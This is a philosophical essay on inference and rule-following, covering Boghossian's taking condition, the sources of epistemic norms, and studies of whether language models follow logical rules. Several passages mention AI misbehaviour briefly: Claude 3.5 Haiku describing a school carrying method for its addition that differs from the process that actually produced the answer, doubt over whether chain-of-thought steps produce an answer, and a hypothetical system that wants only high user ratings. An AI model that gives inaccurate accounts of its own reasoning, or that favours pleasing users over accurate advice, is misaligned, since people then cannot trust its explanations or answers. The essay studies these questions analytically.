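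Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, thinks a more complicated disposition can stop the regress. On his account, someone follows a rule if she is disposed to act in a certain way and for the act to seem right to her relative to that rule. If you ask her for 9 × 6, she may say "54" without calculating. The answer seems right to her, but it might stop seeming right if she checked it, perhaps by subtracting 6 from 60, and she is open to that kind of correction. If you ask her to pick a number at random and she says "54", there is nothing to check. The depressive's thought about suffering is like the random number, as long as it doesn't seem to him to be the correct result of anything.

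Broome thinks that a person with this kind of disposition implicitly takes her premises to support her conclusion. McHugh and Way disagree, because they think "seeming right" is too weak to count as representing a relation of support. Broome's account also has trouble with mistakes. He suggests that an act is right relative to a rule if it would generally seem right however many times the person checked. Kripke's objection applies to this too, since someone adding numbers might forget to carry every time she checked. But Broome can give up this suggestion and keep the rest of his account, because he only needs to distinguish reasoning, including bad reasoning, from mere causation.

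### Reasoning without taking

Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, argues that the regress is a reason to drop the taking condition. If Maya takes all steps of a certain kind to be good ones, she still has to recognise that her present step is of that kind, and this looks like an inference. If she takes only this particular step to be good, we need to know how she came to. There is no limit to the number of steps she could make by modus ponens, so she can't have acquired a separate attitude for each. She seems to need to derive these attitudes from something general, and deriving them is also inferring.

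Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, replies that a general state, such as an intention, can guide someone without any inference. A tennis player intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. When it comes to her left, she hits a backhand without inferring that she should. The guidance needn't be conscious. People who once learned the steps for unlocking a phone now do it while thinking about something else, and recall the steps only when something goes wrong.

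The tennis player example shows that a general intention can guide someone without a further inference. But it also makes the taking condition look less necessary, as Wright had already argued. If an intention can lead the player to hit a backhand without her taking it to support that stroke, it is unclear why two beliefs can't lead Maya to a third in the same way.

On Wright's alternative account, a person infers a conclusion from some premises when she accepts the premises and, for that reason, comes to accept the conclusion. He compares this with ordinary action. If a woman wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge, these are her reasons for going to the kitchen. She doesn't also have to think they are good reasons. A clever dog can act for reasons without having the concept of a reason.

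The background norm here is roughly that people should do what they think will satisfy their desires unless they have an overriding reason not to. But the woman doesn't consult this norm or aim to comply with it. If she consistently did nothing about her supposed desires when she was free to act, we would have no basis for saying that she had them. Wright thinks that basic rules of inference are constitutive norms of the same kind. People have to mostly conform to them to have beliefs at all, but they needn't accept them as rules. He admits that this fits good reasoning better than bad. Some people regularly infer "it didn't rain, so the street isn't wet" from "if it rained, the street is wet", but people don't have to make that mistake to have beliefs.

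McHugh and Way also reject the taking condition and answer the arguments for it. They agree that a mathematician can intend her inference to be deductively valid, but point out that people often reason without any view about whether their premises guarantee the conclusion or only make it likely. Boghossian says that nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms because nobody can directly take the axioms to support it. McHugh and Way reply that this second inability needs explaining too. Finally, they deny that reasoning with an aim requires beliefs about how each step promotes that aim. If it did, people would have to reason from the aim to each step before taking it, and that reasoning would itself need an aim.

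In *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, Hlobil raised a puzzle that seems to favour the condition. It would be very odd for someone to conclude from her horoscope that she will pass a test while judging that the horoscope doesn't support this. If inferring involves taking the horoscope to support the conclusion, she would be contradicting herself. McHugh and Way reply that it is just as odd to believe something while believing that you have no reason to believe it. Yet we can't explain this by saying that every belief comes with a belief that there is a reason for it, because then nobody could have one belief without having infinitely many. The horoscope reader is irrational given her own judgment about the horoscope, and we can say so without supposing that everyone who infers has a view about whether their premises support their conclusion.

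They do accept that people who infer treat their premises as supporting their conclusions. Someone who walks across a frozen pond treats the ice as thick enough, and we can criticise her if it isn't, but she may never have thought about how thick it is. She treats it as thick enough by walking on it, whereas taking it to be thick enough would be a thought that explains why she walks on it.

Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, describes people who couldn't have the thought that taking seems to require. You listen to a post office clerk talking to the customer ahead of you, and it strikes you that the clerk is kind. You are responding to her tone of voice, her expression and the way she handles the parcels, but you couldn't say so if asked. Your conclusion can still be well or badly supported, which Siegel considers a sign of inference. She thinks the way you respond to information makes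 it an inference, without any additional attitude about what supports what. By contrast, someone who notices that the sky is dark and remembers to buy light bulbs might be responding only to a link between the concepts of dark and light. She would have made the same link if she had thought the sky wasn't dark.

Boghossian could reply that you unconsciously take the clerk's manner to show kindness. That is possible, but this unconscious attitude doesn't seem to explain anything that your response to her manner doesn't already explain. Smithies similarly argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the taking condition can't account for all the inferential knowledge that people ordinarily think they have.

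### The reason for which someone believes

All these accounts rely on the basing relation, which is the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. A person can have a good reason for a belief but hold the belief for a bad one. In a variation on another of Siegel's examples, a woman knows some strong moral arguments against eating meat, and she believes that she shouldn't eat the pepperoni on her pizza. But she doesn't base her belief on those arguments. She holds it because a man she dislikes loves pepperoni, and she would change her mind if she heard that he had stopped liking it.

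If we asked her, she might sincerely cite the moral arguments. Boghossian thinks her answer would be evidence about her reason, but citing the arguments couldn't make them her reason, because the reason for which she believes something has to help cause the belief. Similarly, the steps a language model writes may not be what produces its answer.

The man with the stained shirt shows that causation isn't enough. The reason has to produce the belief in the right way, and nobody has said what that way is. Wright admits that he has no analysis of acting for a reason, and Siegel doesn't try to define the inferential kind of response, which leaves a real gap in their accounts. Boghossian concedes in a footnote that the taking condition doesn't fill this gap, because the taking also has to cause the conclusion in the right way. A man could take his premises to support a conclusion, be so alarmed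 by this that he hits his head, and wake up believing the conclusion. The condition therefore has no advantage on the problem that first made it attractive, which is a good reason to side with those who reject it.

### Blind but blameless reasoning

Even if we knew what inference was, we could still ask what entitles people to infer. Boghossian gave an answer in his part of *Blind Reasoning*, a two-part paper with Williamson. In his example, he reads in a concert schedule that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. He sees on the calendar that it is the 20th, so he concludes that she is playing. What justifies this inference?

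A step's validity can't be all that justifies a reasoner in taking it. A leap to Fermat's Last Theorem never leads to a falsehood, but someone who made it without a proof wouldn't be justified. If the reasoner must also know that the step is valid, it isn't enough for him to know that all steps by modus ponens are valid. He still has to reason that this is such a step and is therefore valid, which is a step of much the same kind. Boghossian concluded that some reasoning has to be "blind", meaning that people are justified in doing it even though they couldn't find a justification for it by reflection.

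He thought such reasoning could be blameless because of what it takes to have a concept. Suppose nobody has the concept "if" unless she is willing to infer Q from P and "if P then Q". Then we can hardly blame a person for not checking the rule before she began using it, because until then she couldn't have had any thoughts involving "if".

This argument would justify bad inferences unless we restrict it. The logician Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules: from A, infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B", infer B. Anyone who used it could infer "the moon is cheese" from "it is Tuesday". The philosopher Michael Dummett discussed a real word with a similar defect, the old slur "boche". Its users apply it to anyone German and infer that the person is cruel, but having the concept doesn't entitle them to that conclusion. Boghossian replied that nobody can really follow the rules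 for "tonk", and that concepts like the slur are defective because having them requires accepting a particular belief about the world. By contrast, a physicist can have the concept of a neutrino while denying that neutrinos exist.

Williamson's half of the paper challenges this account of what it takes to have a concept. One reason to doubt the account is that the logician Vann McGee, who seems to understand "if" as well as anyone, published an alleged counterexample to modus ponens in 1985. Schechter and Enoch, in *Meaning and Justification*, argue that facts about meaning or concepts can't fundamentally justify people in using modus ponens. Boghossian has since moved away from blind reasoning too. He now thinks that people rely on a vivid impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are.

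Blind reasoning is compatible with the taking condition, since someone could take her premises to support her conclusion without any grounds for doing so.

### Does inferring involve an evaluation?

The taking condition makes inference depend on norms only if taking is evaluative. If Maya has to think her premises are a good reason to believe the street is wet, and draws the conclusion because of this, then a norm guides every inference she makes. But she might think only that her premises imply the conclusion. On Russell's view of logic, that thought is purely descriptive, though on Field's view she would already be accepting a constraint on what to believe.

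Broome argues that people can reason without any thoughts about what they ought to believe or have reason to believe. He compares a reasoner to someone who avoids the lines between the paving stones as she walks down the street. Stepping on a line seems wrong to her relative to the rule of her game, but she needn't think she has any reason to avoid the lines, and may even tell herself off for being childish. Similarly, a conclusion can seem right to a reasoner relative to modus ponens without her thinking she ought to believe it.

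If McHugh and Way or Siegel are right, a system could infer with no evaluative attitude, but it would still need something to infer from. Wright requires the reasoner to accept premises, and Siegel requires states of mind that can make a conclusion more or less justified. A proof checker has neither, so it doesn't infer Q when it accepts "Q", even on these undemanding accounts.

Boghossian excludes machines for another reason, which is that we hold their designers, builders or users responsible for their reasoning, not the machines themselves. He says he is stipulating which kind of inference interests him, so this doesn't rule out a machine that gets from its premises to its conclusion the same way Luke gets from the bicycle to the belief that Drew is somewhere else.

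## Where would the authority of norms of reasoning come from?

People can infer without thinking about what they ought to believe, but others can still criticize their inferences. Suppose Owen dreams that his lottery ticket will win and concludes that it will. His sister tells him that a dream is no reason to believe this, and he asks why he should care. She could answer that he will spend money he doesn't have, or that someone who formed all his beliefs this way wouldn't really be thinking. She could insist that the evidence is against him, whatever he happens to want. Or she could admit that people like her simply disapprove of trusting dreams.

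Philosophers have developed each of these answers into a theory of what gives epistemic norms their authority, that is, why a reasoner should follow them.

### Norms as means to an end

Instrumentalists think the rules of good reasoning are like the rules of good baking. People who want bread should let the dough rise, and people who want true beliefs should follow the evidence. Quine compared the study of these rules to engineering. Once we have fixed the goal, "you ought to weigh the evidence" only describes what works. This view is attractive because it needs no facts beyond what people want and which methods achieve it.

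Instrumentalists hold that epistemic rationality is just instrumental rationality in pursuit of epistemic goals, such as having true beliefs. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), a seminar handout, collects the philosopher Thomas Kelly's definitions of both kinds of rationality. A person is epistemically rational when she believes what her evidence strongly supports and doesn't believe what it makes improbable, and instrumentally rational when she takes the means to her ends. Kelly's well-known objection to instrumentalism, published in 2003, is that what people have reason to believe doesn't seem to depend on their goals in this way.

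Suppose Maya has recorded a football match and is trying not to find out the score. A man on the bus announces that her team lost 3–0. She didn't want a true belief about the score, but she now has an excellent reason to believe that her team lost, and it would be irrational to go on thinking they won.

An instrumentalist might reply that good reasoning serves every goal. Oza (2020), in *The Value of Thinking and the Normativity of Logic*, links this reply to the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, who doubted that all people share any particular goal, because some people are quite strange. But people have to reason to work out how to pursue any goal, so the norms of reasoning could apply to everyone who has goals. This is a good argument for a general habit of following the evidence. It doesn't explain Maya's reason on the bus, because she knows exactly what she wants, and believing the man frustrates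 it.

Other instrumentalists appeal to the goals of groups. Maya's friends may rely on her for football news, so her community does better if its members follow the evidence, whatever each of them wants. Gélineau (2025), in *The true, the good and the justified*, objects that norms based on usefulness to a community would be very different from ours. Such norms might allow one villager to believe something absurd if this gave the other villagers more true beliefs. They often wouldn't favour believing something over suspending judgement, because the community would do equally well either way. They also don't satisfactorily determine what a castaway should believe. Gélineau concludes that the value of truth explains only some epistemic norms, and that others come from the proper working of the mechanisms that form people's beliefs.

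Instrumentalists can reply more simply that the man's announcement makes it very probable that Maya's team lost, whatever she wants. If she went on believing that they had won, we could call her belief irrational and mean only that her evidence made it improbable. She may still have no reason to care about this. The drawback is that if Owen could afford the ticket and preferred to spend a happy week expecting to be rich, his sister could tell him that he is almost certainly wrong, but not that he ought to change his mind.

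If instrumentalists are right, a system with no desires has no reason to reason well, though its users have reasons to correct it because they want true answers. A system that wanted only high ratings from its users would have a strong reason to find out what they liked. It would have a reason to find out whether its medical advice was true only if the advice's accuracy affected the ratings.

### Norms as the rules of the game

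Owen's sister needn't appeal to his desires if norms of reasoning are part of what thinking is. They would then be constitutive rules in Searle's sense, like the rules of chess, without which nobody could castle or give check. If a player asks why she can't castle through check, "that's how chess works" is a complete answer. Similarly, if the norms of logic are constitutive of thinking, they apply to anyone who thinks, whatever she wants.

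People can break a rule that defines what they are doing. Leech (2017), in *The Normativity of Kant's Logical Laws*, contrasts sonnets with football. A poem with twelve lines isn't a sonnet at all, but a player who punches the ball towards the goal is still playing football, as long as punching it counts as a foul. If nobody treated punching the ball as either allowed or forbidden, they would be playing something else. Leech calls rules like football's "constitutive norms". An activity is football because these rules are the standard for judging it.

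Scholars disagree about whether Kant thought of logic this way. According to students' notes on his lectures, he said that logic concerns how we ought to think, but also that we couldn't use the understanding at all without the laws of logic. Tolley takes Kant to mean that illogical thoughts are impossible, as twelve-line sonnets are. Logic would then set no norm for thinking, because a norm must be possible to break. Leech replies with an example from the *Critique of Pure Reason*. Kant presents one apparently good argument that the world is finite in extent and another that it is infinite, and he uses the contradiction to reject an assumption behind both. Readers have to be able to think the contradiction to follow his reasoning, so Kant seems to need contradictory thoughts to be possible, though bad.

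Frege's remark that logic prescribes how to think "if one is to think at all" could similarly mean that someone who recognised no logical standards wouldn't be thinking. William Taschek, who reads Frege this way, says that to recognise these standards, a thinker must be able to recognise logical mistakes in her own and other people's reasoning, at least when she is sincere and reflective and perhaps after some prompting. She must also feel an unconditional obligation to correct any mistake she notices in her own reasoning.

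This leaves plenty of room for error. Suppose a woman says that all the shops are shut and then suggests buying bread at the bakery, which she thinks is open. If someone reminds her that a bakery is a shop, she will take back one of her claims, even if she has never heard of any law of logic. As Leech points out, if thinkers had to know the laws and when to apply them, only people who had successfully studied logic could think.

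Oza doubts that an activity counts as thinking because it is open to assessment. Logic is a standard for thinking but not for shovelling snow, and some difference between the two activities must explain this. On Oza's account, thinkers must be disposed to conform to some logical rules, because nobody could see that one thought supports another without some tendency to move from the first to the second. This tendency can fail when thinkers are tired or the thoughts are complicated, so they can make mistakes, but they can't be illogical all the time.

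David Enoch's 2006 objection to constitutive accounts of action applies here too. Christine Korsgaard had argued that principles of practical reason are constitutive of acting, and that by following them people make themselves into unified agents and stop being at the mercy of competing impulses. Enoch imagined a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but doesn't aim at this unity and is happy without it, and asked why she should want to be an agent. Oza raises the same question about thinking. Suppose Owen makes a policy of trusting his dreams, and his sister proves that what he does no longer counts as thinking. He can reply that he is content to do something very similar to thinking. Similarly, the fact that a game allowing castling through check wouldn't be chess is no reason to avoid playing it.

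We could answer that Owen can't coherently ask why he should think, because asking for an argument is already thinking. Oza isn't satisfied with this, because a theory of logic's authority should explain why thinking matters, and silencing one sceptic doesn't do that. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) defends constitutive accounts by arguing that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norms comes from, and so have greatly overestimated the force of Enoch's objection.

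Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Similarly, a man may have had no reason to become a father, but once he is one, he has a reason to feed his daughter. Yet that reason seems to come from her hunger, not from the definition of "father". If reasons to think logically are similar, we still have to find a source for them other than the definition of "agent".

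Oza bases the authority of logical rules on human flourishing. A man might have an irresistible drive to chop onions all day, but the drive wouldn't justify the chopping, because he could live well without it. Oza thinks people can't live well without thinking, so logical rules have authority because they are constitutive of thinking. This seems to me the right kind of answer to Enoch, but it changes the theory. The rules define what thinking requires, but explaining why thinking matters takes a judgement about what is good for people.

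Constitutive norms apply to anything that thinks, whatever it desires, so a machine without desires could still be subject to them if it thinks. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett held that having concepts requires being interpretable as at least minimally sensitive to logical norms. On this view, a machine that fell short wouldn't be reasoning at all, so it couldn't be reasoning badly, just as a cat that walks across a chessboard hasn't made an illegal move. We could test part of Taschek's requirement by showing a machine flawed arguments, including its own, and seeing whether it found the flaws. Testing whether it felt an obligation to correct them is much harder. If Oza is right about flourishing, a machine might think without having any reason to think well, because it is unclear whether anything is good for a machine.

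### Reasons that hold whatever anyone wants

Owen's desires don't affect whether his ticket will win, and his sister may think they don't affect what he has reason to believe either. On that view, his reasons are categorical, meaning that they don't depend on his desires or on social convention. Moral reasons seem to be categorical. A man tormenting a dog has a reason to stop, even if he enjoys it and his neighbours see nothing wrong with it.

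Moral error theorists agree that moral judgements presuppose categorical reasons, but they deny that there are any. In their view, a reason for action exists only where a desire or convention explains it, so moral judgements are as mistaken as astrology. Terence Cuneo's *The Normative Web* (2007) is an influential defence of the reply that moral reasons have "companions in guilt". If this objection defeats moral reasons, it defeats reasons for belief too, and hardly anyone wants to give those up. Cowie (2015), in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists*, sets out a simple version of the argument:

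1. If the error theorists' objection to categorical reasons is sound, there are no categorical reasons for belief.
2. There are categorical reasons for belief.
3. So the error theorists' objection is not sound.

Philosophers call the first premise the parity premise and the second the epistemic existence premise. The conclusion removes an objection to moral facts but doesn't establish that there are any.

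Cuneo supported the second premise by arguing that if it were false, nobody would have a reason to believe anything, including that the premise was false. No belief would be justified or unjustified, and no argument would be valid, since he thought that an argument's premises typically serve as evidence for its conclusion. Error theorists reply that a theory can be true even if nobody has a categorical reason to believe it. They can also accept that there is evidence while rejecting categorical reasons, which is where Cowie's "master argument" starts.

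Evidence e supports a hypothesis h, given background information b, when it makes the hypothesis more probable:

P(h | e and b) > P(h | b).

Suppose the probability that it rained last night is 0.2. The probability that the street is wet is 0.9 if it rained and 0.1 if it didn't. When Maya sees that the street is wet, the probability of rain rises from 0.2 to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.69. The calculation includes nothing about what she wants or ought to believe.

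Cowie asks whether categorical reasons for belief are just relations of this kind. If they aren't, an error theorist can accept that a departure board showing a train at 8.25 makes that time probable, while denying that anyone has a categorical reason to believe it. She already denies that torturing innocent people is morally wrong, so she can deny this too without embarrassment. The companions argument then gives her no reason to accept its second premise.

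Suppose that reasons for belief are relations of evidential support. Then they reduce to facts about probability, which aren't normative. Error theorists object to categorical reasons mainly because they think such reasons would be irreducibly normative. That objection wouldn't apply to reasons for belief, but it would still apply to moral reasons unless those also reduce to non-normative facts. So on this view, the first premise is false.

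Cowie thinks trivial truths show that having evidence for a belief isn't the same as having a reason to hold it. If Maya has evidence about how many tiles are on a station ceiling but no use for the answer, it is hard to see why she ought to form a belief about it. Her evidence may be like a legal reason to do something terrible in a country with unjust laws. The legal reason exists, but people have a genuine reason to act on it only if they have a reason to follow the law.

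Defenders of the companions argument can ask why moral reasons couldn't reduce to something too. Cowie suggests several differences between moral reasons and reasons for belief. People seem to need a desire in order to act, but not in order to believe. Belief seems to aim at truth, whereas action has no similar aim that would give rise to moral reasons. Or people's moral concepts may be too unsettled for a reduction to capture. Cowie admits that each suggestion depends on a disputed theory.

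Campbell (2017) defends both premises in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. Campbell finds a similar absurdity in "I have evidence for this, but no reason to believe it", but doubts that both halves could be true in this case. A child with no interest in mathematics still has a reason to believe that 2 + 2 = 4. Maya may decide whether to investigate the ceiling, but once she has the evidence, she has a reason to believe what it supports. Similarly, people can choose whether to make a promise, but once made, it binds them regardless of what they want.

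Campbell also denies that we can opt out of the norms of belief as we can opt out of a game. If two players disagree about whether a ball is out, each can go and play by their own rules. But if explorers found animals on another planet that looked like tigers and ate only grass, people who disagreed about whether these were tigers couldn't settle the question that way. They would have to look for evidence, such as the animals' ancestry, and in deciding what counts as evidence they would also settle what their beliefs about tigers are about. Campbell concludes that a state of mind on which evidence had no bearing wouldn't represent the world. On the parity premise, Campbell thinks that reasons for belief can't reduce to probabilities any more than moral reasons can, because a reason is always a reason for somebody and a probability relation between two facts doesn't involve anyone.

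The sentence about evidence is odd, but how odd depends on the situation. A commuter rushing for a train could sensibly say that she has evidence about the number of ceiling tiles but no reason to form a belief about it. It would be strange for her to say this if she were trying to work out how many there were. Constitutivists can explain the difference without categorical reasons, because going by the evidence is part of what it is to try to answer a question. Campbell's reply relies on the further claim that what a belief is about always depends partly on the believer's attitudes. Many philosophers reject that claim, so error theorists don't have to accept the second premise.

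In *Moral and Epistemic Error Theory* (2018), Jonas Olson attacks the parity premise, which he states as the claim that if moral reasons are irreducibly normative, so are reasons for belief. People usually conclude that if there are no irreducibly normative reasons, there are no reasons of either kind. Olson argues that we can plausibly reject both the premise and this conclusion. Error theorists could then keep talking about reasons for belief, perhaps meaning only that some evidence makes a claim probable or that believing it would serve someone's goals.

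If there are categorical reasons for belief, they apply to any system that has beliefs, including one with no desires. The system that wanted only high ratings would have a reason to believe what the evidence showed about its medical advice, even if its users preferred a comforting falsehood. But a reason can apply to a machine without having any effect on it, just as it can with the man tormenting the dog.

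### Attitudes and conventions

Owen's sister may not be reporting a fact about reasons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Field has three general worries about such facts: it is hard to see how they would fit into a scientific picture of the world, it is hard to see how we could find out about them, and they would need a mysterious power to motivate us. Expressivists avoid all three worries by treating "you shouldn't believe that" as an expression of disapproval. This also explains why people who call a belief irrational don't usually adopt it. People can still argue about which norms to accept, since their attitudes can conflict and they can give each other considerations for changing them.

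The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci has a related view, which he calls "epistemic communism". He thinks people call certain ways of reasoning "rational" to coordinate the rules they use, which makes it more efficient to find things out together. For example, if Ann and Ben reason the same way, Ben can accept Ann's conclusion about the trains without going through the timetable himself. Dogramaci draws the pessimistic conclusion that there is no general theory of rationality to find.

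These views seem to make good reasoning depend on what people approve of. If everyone approved of trusting dreams, would Owen be right to trust his? Expressivists can say no, because we disapprove of trusting dreams wherever people do it, including in imaginary societies. Someone who bases the norms on convention can reply that people who trusted dreams would give each other bad information about trains. But this matters only if they want good information, so the reply relies on the instrumentalist's answer.

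We can disapprove of a system's inferences even if the system has no desires. Our disapproval is useful when we rely on the system's answers, because it may lead someone to correct them. But if these views are right, no further fact makes it true that the system ought to reason differently. A system with unusual desires might have different attitudes to evidence from ours, and we could oppose those attitudes without being able to show that the system had overlooked a fact about reasons.

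### Why parity doesn't make epistemic skill moral skill

Even if Cuneo is right that moral and epistemic facts stand or fall together, a reasoner who is good at recognising what the evidence supports may not be able to recognise what is right. The parity premise is about which facts exist, not how anyone detects them. Facts about French grammar and facts about Finnish grammar are the same kind of fact, so an argument that there were no such facts in one language would threaten the other, but someone can speak perfect French without knowing any Finnish. Similarly, a detective may see that the fingerprints point to the butler without seeing that she shouldn't announce this to his children at dinner, because that takes a different kind of knowledge.

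Cowie's dilemma makes it even harder to argue from skill at estimating probabilities to skill at moral reasoning. Suppose a system's estimates are very accurate. If reasons for belief are just relations of evidential support, the system detects them, but they may be too unlike moral reasons for its success to have any bearing on morality. If reasons for belief are something more, they may be like moral reasons, but we can't infer from accurate estimates that the system detects them. A weather program can calculate a 0.69 probability of rain without recognising that this gives anyone a reason to believe anything.

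## Do language models follow rules of inference?

If a language model has the rule modus ponens at all, it learned the rule in training, whereas a weather program gets its 0.69 from a formula that a programmer wrote. Researchers therefore have to look for the rule in the model's answers, in the numbers inside it and in the steps it writes out.

Most of the models in the studies below came out in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones outperform them, so their scores are poor evidence of what the best systems can do now. The kinds of mistakes they made are more useful, because accounts of rule-following disagree about which mistakes are serious.

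### Form and content

Modus ponens applies regardless of subject, so a system that follows it shouldn't do worse on one subject than another. Millière and Buckner report that Lampinen and colleagues found in 2024 that language models judged arguments more accurately when the logically correct answer also matched common sense. People have the same weakness. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds, and they find this much easier when the rule is about underage drinking than when it is about letters and numbers. The models were also less confident on the problems that took people longer.

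Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated form from content more carefully. They wrote templates for 11 "deontic" patterns, about what is obligatory or permitted, and eight matching patterns about what is certain or possible. For example, "A is not permitted, so A is not obligatory" matches "A is not possible, so A is not certain". They filled the templates with ordinary content (eating breakfast isn't obligatory), content that offends common sense (caring for your children isn't obligatory) and nonsense (it isn't obligatory to flibbertigibbet). This produced 640 deontic problems and 480 about certainty, to which they added 960 syllogisms (arguments with two premises). Five models, including GPT-4o, had to say whether each conclusion followed.

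Without any worked examples, GPT-4o got 84 per cent of the deontic problems right and 94 per cent of those about certainty. Its deontic score was 94 per cent with ordinary content, 87 per cent with nonsense and 72 per cent with content that offended common sense. The inference patterns were almost the same for all three kinds of content, so most of the difference must come from the content. Three other models also did best with ordinary content. The paper reports the opposite for the fifth, Phi-4, but its two percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems only if they are swapped. One worked example of each inference pattern raised GPT-4o's deontic score to 97 per cent, though Ozeki and colleagues warn that such gains may come from matching surface patterns.

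GPT-4o had trouble with negation in the syllogisms. Suppose that if Mia is a first-year student, she must submit assignments. GPT-4o was good at concluding from "she is a first-year" that she must submit them, and at not concluding from "she must submit them" that she is a first-year. It did worse with "she isn't required to submit them, so she isn't a first-year", which is valid. It did particularly badly with "she isn't a first-year, so she isn't required to submit them", which is invalid, since second-years may have to submit them too. One of these harder patterns is valid and the other is invalid, but both contain negation, which suggests that the difficulty was with negation rather than validity.

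Whether some of the apparent mistakes are real depends on the standard we apply. Given the premise that you must look after your health, GPT-4o didn't accept the conclusion that you "can choose" to do so. The benchmark counts this as wrong, because whatever is obligatory is permitted. But GPT-4o's explanation was that "can choose" makes the matter optional, which is how most English speakers would read it. Ozeki and colleagues also attribute the failure to how the problems word permission. They still consider it a sign of inconsistency, because models tended to accept the equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory".

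The patterns with "or" are more worrying. The models did well at inferring "You may travel to Japan" from "You may travel to Japan or France", which sounds right although standard deontic logic doesn't allow it. They also tended to accept the inference from "You may learn to sing" to "You may learn to sing or dance", which standard deontic logic does allow. There is a case for each inference, but nobody should accept both, because together they take us from "you may sing" to "you may sing or rob a bank", and then to "you may rob a bank". Prior's "tonk" causes the same problem. A reasoner who applied both rules wherever they fitted would end up permitting everything. The models obviously don't do that, so they probably weren't applying either rule wherever it fitted.

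*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tests 24 models on ProofGrid, a benchmark of 15 tasks in which models write, check or complete proofs. The proofs use abstract symbols with no subject matter, in a notation simple enough to explain in a short prompt. A program checks each proof, ignoring trivial slips in the notation and reporting the first real error.

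On one basic proof-writing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94 per cent, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49 and GPT-4.1 scored 35. On a popular set of mathematics problems graded only on their final answers, the three models scored within four points of each other. OpenAI advertised a score of 99.5 per cent for its o4-mini model on a 2025 mathematics competition, but the model scored 6 per cent on a harder ProofGrid task. So a model can be very good at getting answers without being good at writing valid steps. But it is hard to see how Gemini could have scored 94 per cent by associating particular words with each other, because the symbols had no meaning.

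Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often planned a proof well and then got individual steps wrong. We would expect the reverse from a simple rule-following machine, which never gets a step wrong but may have no plan for the proof.

Content can still affect the judgments of models from 2026. In Loi's experiment, GPT-6 Sol rated the same argument differently depending on who had supposedly written it. But the experiment tested judgments of an argument's strength, not of whether its conclusion followed, and we can't assume that the newest models would make GPT-4o's mistakes with breakfast and childcare.

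### What happens inside

The best-understood example of a rule inside a neural network is addition on a clock face. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 is 37. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. At first the network memorised those sums and failed on the rest, but after much more training it got the rest right too.

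Nanda and colleagues worked out how. The network turns each number into an angle, as if it were the position of a clock hand. Let w be 2πk/113, where k is a whole number that says how many times the hand goes round as we count from 0 to 113. The network combines the angles for a and b using a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct answer, because the hand has then gone round a whole number of times. A wrong answer can score nearly 1 for one value of k, so the network adds the scores for several values, and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them. When the researchers removed the parts of the network that used these values of k, it failed, but it still worked when they removed the rest.

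In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of components estimates that the answer is in the low nineties. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. The only number of about the right size that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Claude's answer conforms to that rule, but the researchers found that a different process produced it. Claude probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add by being trained to predict the results.

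Finding the mechanism only partly answers Kripke. It helps rule out quaddition, as looking inside an adding machine does, and on the clock with 113 hours researchers can even check every possible sum. But suppose Claude's estimate of size gets too rough for very long numbers, so that its answers are wrong. We could say that it adds badly, or that it is very good at a slightly different operation. A complete diagram of the components would be the same in both cases, so we couldn't use it to decide between the two descriptions.

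Millière and Buckner argue that researchers can show that an internal state carries information about something, and that changing the state changes the output, without showing that the state can be incorrect. To show that it can be incorrect, we need a theory of what the state is supposed to do. Such theories usually appeal to a history of selection, as Millikan's does. Once we have such a theory, knowing the mechanism is very useful. Suppose Claude answers 94 to 36 + 59. If its last-digit components register a 4, and forcing them to register a 5 changes the answer to 95, we have good evidence that they misrepresented the digit and that this caused the mistake.

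Addition isn't inference, but there is similar evidence about logic. In a 2025 study described by Millière and Buckner, Wu and colleagues trained a network on small programs that set variables equal to numbers or to other variables, such as "a = 5, b = a, c = b". To find the value of c, the network had to follow the chain back to 5. It first learned shortcuts that worked only for some programs, then a method that worked for any variables and values. This shows that such networks can learn a general method from suitable examples, but it doesn't show that models trained on ordinary text do.

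In 2025, Kim and colleagues studied models of that kind and found a circuit (a small part of the network that does a particular job) that handled syllogisms the same way whatever their subject. But knowledge of the world stored elsewhere in the network could override the circuit when the two conflicted. If something similar happened in GPT-4o, it would explain why the model did better with nonsense than with claims about neglecting children, since it has no stored knowledge of flibbertigibbeting to interfere.

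This makes content effects weaker evidence against rule-following than they first appear. A tired juror may accept a bad argument because she already believes the defendant is guilty, but we don't conclude from her mistake that she has no grasp of what follows from what.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

The steps that a reasoning model writes before answering may not be its reasons for the answer. Claude's explanation of its sum is grounds for doubt, but Claude gave that explanation after answering. A chain of thought comes before the answer and could help to produce it.

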